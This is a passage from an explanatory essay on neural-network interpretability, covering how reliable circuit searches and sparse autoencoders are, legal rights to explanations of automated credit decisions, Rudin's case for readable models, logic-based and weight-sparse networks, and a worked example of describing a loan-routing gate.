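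Chen and colleagues conclude that both mechanisms operate in the normal model, but this is uncertain. Switching off the first circuit leaves 93% of the second circuit's connections in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, no better than guessing. The second circuit must therefore either depend on the 7% of its connections that it shares with the first or work only when most of the network is off. In the latter case, the search may have assembled a mechanism that the full model doesn't use.

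The choice of method also affects the explanation. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched GPT-2 small for circuits for the same task, using 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work. About half produced a circuit, and a fixed procedure turned each circuit into a statement about where in the model the computation happens and how widely it is spread. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the computation in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late layers.

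Much of this disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only by whether they were mainly in early, middle or late layers, 27% of pairs disagreed, compared with 38% for random circuits. The method's results are therefore more consistent than chance, but one analyst's result is still weak evidence of what another would find. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also cites work in which prompts built from different sentence templates for this task led to systematically different circuits.

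A search for the smallest explanation may not find it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an example with three components in which removing any one breaks the circuit, but removing a particular two leaves it working. A search that removes one component at a time would stop at three and miss the working one-component circuit.

More evidence from inside the network can narrow the choice. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built 600 transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some sort the list and others count, but all are at least 96% accurate. They compared the models' internal activations while varying components that don't affect the answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting.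 The test shows whether two models work in the same way but does not identify the algorithm.

### Randomised networks as a control

A method that finds equally good explanations in a network with random weights provides no evidence about what training produced. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics showed a dead salmon "responding" to photographs of people. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and comparing the results. In one demonstration, a simple classifier could partly predict whether a film review was positive from the activations of an untrained language model.

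Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied this control to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained autoencoders on the activations of Pythia language models and of copies with random weights, then had another language model describe the features and tested the descriptions on text. In many settings, especially for the larger models, the descriptions scored similarly for trained and random networks.

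The descriptions can still be correct, because a random network turns each word into its own pattern of activations, and a feature can therefore respond to a single word that the description names. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens in every layer, while those in trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A high score is evidence that a description fits the feature, but detecting learned computation requires other evidence, such as this difference between layers.

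Randomising the autoencoder instead of the network tests whether the features themselves are meaningful. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of autoencoders at or near random values and trained only the rest. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of whether editing features changes the model's output as intended, they scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones scored 0.72. An intervention can therefore succeed even when the features are partly random.

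Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of four types of autoencoder accounted for 71% of the variation in these activations but recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth type recovered 43%. If real models are similar, rules written in terms of autoencoder features may be unable to describe rare properties of the input, and tests on ordinary text would seldom reveal the omission.

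## When a rule description is needed and when something else serves better

A rule set that is good enough for one purpose can be useless for another. An engineer certifying a component needs a rule that holds for every permitted input, even if it is hard to read, while a person refused a loan needs a short, accurate explanation of that one decision.

### Explaining a decision to the person it affects

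The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU Court of Justice explained what this requires. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested good credit.

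The Court held that she could require an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because they are not concise and intelligible. It could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency considers some of the information a trade secret, it must show that information to the authority or court, which decides how much she may see.

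This rules out the exact tree of a ReLU network, which is far too long. It presumably also rules out a short surrogate that disagrees with the system about this customer, even if its average fidelity is high, because it does not describe what the agency applied to her. A statement about different data needs no rules, since the company can change the data and run the system again.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the organisation that uses a high-risk system. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, the explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right formally applies already, because the Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026 and the amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, leaves Article 86 unchanged. But that regulation postpones the rules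 that classify the relevant systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027, so people probably can't rely on the right before then. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the postponed uses.

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give the specific principal reasons for refusing credit, with the refusal or on request. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. However, the official commentary does not require the lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

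These texts all concern the decision as a whole. None of them requires rules about an internal module, and even a perfect description of one layer would not satisfy them. Such a description could still help a lender check that its stated reasons are the real ones.

### Finding faults, certifying, learning and predicting

A description used to find faults has to reproduce the module's mistakes, but it doesn't have to cover everything the module does. Towell and Shavlik's promoter rules gave the right answer in about nine in ten of the cases the network got wrong, so they are nearly useless for finding its faults. A rule only has to suggest inputs to test. If the network fails on one of them, that establishes the fault, even if the rule is inaccurate elsewhere.

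For certification, a rule must be true for every input in a stated range, and a computer can check this without anyone understanding the module. A rule that covers only a tenth of the inputs can be enough if those are the dangerous ones.

Someone who wants to learn about the domain needs accuracy more than fidelity to the network. Towell and Shavlik's rules suggested that the twist of the DNA helix matters little for recognising promoters, which would be worth knowing even if the network had reached its answers differently. Evidence for such a claim has to come from biology or new data, because a network's weights also correct for correlated inputs.

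When a new input is available, running the module is quicker than predicting its output from rules, and always gives the right answer. Rules help when the inputs don't exist yet, when there are too many to try, or when a person has to anticipate the module's behaviour while working with it. In these cases, the rules must be usable without the module. The rules that Cavalcante and Rocha extracted from graph networks don't meet this requirement, because their conditions depend on an explanation of the model's own prediction.

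### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2019), in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, argues that people often should not need post-hoc explanations. An explanation that agreed with the model on every input could replace the model. Any other explanation is wrong on some inputs, and the person relying on it may not know which ones.

She then argues that readable models often lose little or no accuracy when the data consist of meaningful, named quantities. One of her examples is a list of three short rules about age, sex and previous offences that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool whose formula is secret. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well.

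The first step is strongest against surrogates meant to cover every input. A rule can also be true but partial, like the three rules for Craven's neuron without a default, and such a rule doesn't mislead readers who know which inputs it covers. The second step fits some of the older evidence, since Craven and Shavlik's extracted trees were almost as accurate as the networks. But trees fitted directly to the data did worse than the extracted trees, so in those experiments the network helped produce a more accurate readable model.

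One reply to Rudin is that many models are already in use. Replacing a model does not explain the decisions it has already made, and the customer in the Austrian case was entitled to an account of the procedure the agency had actually applied. This justifies explaining past decisions, but not keeping the model.

Another reply is that for some tasks no readable model performs as well. On LunarLander, for example, Marton and colleagues' directly trained tree remained far behind the neural network. The gap is presumably much larger for general language tasks, where nobody has written a short rule list that competes with a language model. In such cases Rudin's condition of equal performance is not met, although researchers still have to try the readable alternatives before concluding this.

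Researchers may also want to understand the network itself. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes the hope of reading a network "the way we read a computer program". A more readable model with the same accuracy would not serve that aim, because it would be a different system.

### Networks that can be read as formulas

Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, cites Rudin's argument as a reason to train networks whose weights spell out a logical formula. Łukasiewicz logic allows degrees of truth between 0 and 1. "Not x" is 1 − x, "x and y" is max(0, x + y − 1), and "x or y" is min(1, x + y). A neuron that raises negative totals to 0 and lowers totals above 1 to 1 computes these operations exactly if it has suitable weights and a suitable bias:

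| Weight of x | Weight of y | Bias | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | x and y |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | x or y |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | x and not y |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | x or not y |

A neuron with p inputs of weight 1 and n inputs of weight −1 computes "and" if its bias is 1 − p, and "or" if its bias is n. When every neuron fits this pattern, substituting the formulas layer by layer gives an exact formula for the whole network.

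Whole-number weights alone do not guarantee this. A neuron with three weights of 1 and a bias of −1 is fully on if at least two of its three binary inputs are on, so it computes neither "and" nor "or". Leandro's method then splits the neuron into two-input neurons and keeps the closest match. Two candidates are "(x and y) or z", which is wrong when only z is on, and "(x or y) and z", which is wrong when only x and y are on. Each has a fidelity of 7/8 on binary inputs.

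Leandro's clearest success is on MONK-3, an artificial classification problem about robots. One network gave the formula "not (body shape or jacket colour)", where the terms presumably stand for an octagonal body and a blue jacket. The formula was 97.2% accurate. Leandro attributes the 2.8% error to noisy labels, but the rule that generated the data also accepts robots with a green jacket and a sword. The formula wrongly rejects the octagonal ones, which make up 12 of the 432 possible robots, or 2.8%. The formula describes the network exactly, but the network had missed this part of the rule.

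That network was one of ten, and their average accuracy was only 71.4%. The same training method averaged 57.0% on heart disease, while always answering "healthy" would score roughly 60%. Craven and Shavlik's ordinary trees and networks both did much better on heart disease data. Leandro also reports a five-variable formula for heart disease with an accuracy of 85.0%. This conflicts with the results table, where all ten networks trained with the method behind that formula scored 60.0%.

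Leandro also extends the approach to deeper networks with shortcuts, which add a layer's input to its output. The neuron that combines the two computes "and" or "or", provided its bias is −1 or 0. This makes the network's overall structure readable, but not any layer whose own weights don't fit the pattern. These networks demonstrate exact reading well, but so far they are a poor replacement for accurate models.

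### Transformers with few connections

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* takes a less strict approach. OpenAI's researchers trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, but they could have any strength.

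The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components that kept the loss low with every other component fixed at its average activation. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits from ordinary models with the same general ability.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. In an early MLP, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. The parts involved have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so the nine cover only their role in this task.

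Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "opening bracket" signal over the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After 10 tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets gives 0.2 and a flat list with one gives 0.1, so both answers are right. After 20 tokens, the nested list gives only 0.1, so we would expect the model to mistake it for a flat one.

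The full model made this mistake on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment produced the opposite error. This is the strongest result in the paper, because a short description predicted failures that the researchers then found in complete models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers struggled to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The researchers also interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

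Removing weights from a finished model would take less compute, but it seems to help less. The pruned image transformers in *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) had more clearly separated groups of neurons, but their decisions were no simpler. Their circuits contained fewer weights only because the models had fewer overall, and the share of a model's weights that its circuits used did not shrink.

The OpenAI researchers tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary model already in use, with small translators between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change back, the ordinary model became much more likely to switch marks. They call these results preliminary.

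A small circuit can still misrepresent the model it comes from. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) reproduced most of the main results on simple stories and then tested the search for circuits. One test used a nonsense task, in which "is" had to follow a male name and "when" a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about ten nodes. The search can therefore assemble behaviour that the full model presumably doesn't have.

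In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". The two names always had opposite genders during the search, so a circuit could match the gender of the first name or choose the opposite of the second's. Of 100 searches, 77 found a circuit with a low enough loss, but many of these circuits failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, while the full model still gave the right word an average probability of 0.81.

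Drori attributes the problem to the search rather than to sparse training. The criticism also applies less directly to OpenAI's circuits, because Drori mostly set removed components to zero instead of to their averages, which gave smaller and possibly less faithful circuits. The bracket result is better supported than the others because the researchers tested it on the full model.

### How people cope with rules

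A true rule is useful only to someone who can apply it. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) asked 51 participants to answer questions using decision tables, binary trees, axis-aligned rules or oblique rules. Participants were most accurate, fastest and most confident with the tables. Larger descriptions were harder to use in every format. The same rules can therefore be more or less useful depending on their layout, which a count of conditions does not measure.

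Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied the rules shown to people in online experiments about invented aliens. Longer rules and extra intermediate concepts slowed people down, while repeating a term mattered less. Chained rules such as those of xDNN(ASP) may also slow readers down, because they stay short by introducing intermediate terms. People also found it harder to work out whether a changed input would alter the answer than to apply the rules directly. It is therefore better to tell a refused applicant whether a change would alter the decision than to provide the rules needed to work that out.

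A readable model does not necessarily help people find its faults. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. People who saw the weights of a model with only two inputs were best at predicting its output. But seeing a model's weights made people worse at noticing its large mistakes on unusual apartments, apparently because they had too much information to attend to.

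### Choosing for one module

Suppose a lender's network contains a gate that sends each loan application to either a standard or a strict scoring model. The gate is a single neuron with three inputs: the loan as a share of the €50,000 maximum (a), the share of income that goes to existing debts (d), and the share of the last ten payments that the applicant missed (m). It chooses the strict model if

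3.97a + 3.06d + 1.94m − 3.02 > 0

If the lender only wants to know whether a software update has changed the routing, a test suite is enough. If 3,000 recent applications all go to the same model as before, the update probably reroutes fewer than 0.1% of similar applications.

Staff who need to anticipate the gate could use a rule list:

- if the loan is at least €38,100, then strict
- if the loan is at least €30,000 and debts take at least 25% of income, then strict
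- otherwise, standard

The first two rules always describe the gate correctly, but the default is sometimes wrong. For example, an applicant who wants €20,000 and spends 60% of income on debts goes to the strict model. The lender would have to measure how often such exceptions occur before giving staff the list.

A proof is appropriate if company policy says that every loan of €40,000 or more must go to the strict model. The least favourable case is a loan of exactly €40,000 with no debts and no missed payments, which gives 3.97 × 0.8 − 3.02 = 0.16. This is above zero, so the gate always follows the policy. If the bias were −3.2, the gate would break the policy only for applicants with almost no debts who want between €40,000 and about €40,300, and 3,000 past applications might not include any such applicants.

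The lender could also replace the gate with a scorecard that chooses the strict model if 4a + 3d + 2m > 3. The scorecard's total, after subtracting 3, never differs from the gate's by more than 0.11, so only borderline applications can change models. Because the scorecard would then choose the model itself, its fidelity to the old gate would no longer matter. The lender would only have to check that lending decisions are as good as before.

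None of this is enough to explain a refusal. Suppose the strict model rejects an applicant who wants €30,000, spends 30% of income on debts and has missed no payments. The gate would have selected the standard model if debts took less than about 21% of income, but the standard model might have rejected the applicant too. The lender has to run the whole system with different figures to find out what would have changed the result.

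The choice is harder if the gate reads thousands of unnamed activations instead of three named quantities. A proof about loans would then have to include all the earlier layers, because a proof about the gate alone would only cover activations. If a scorecard based on the application form routes loans equally well, replacing the gate with it is simplest. If it does not, the lender has to test the whole system, and rules extracted from the gate are most useful for suggesting which applications to try.
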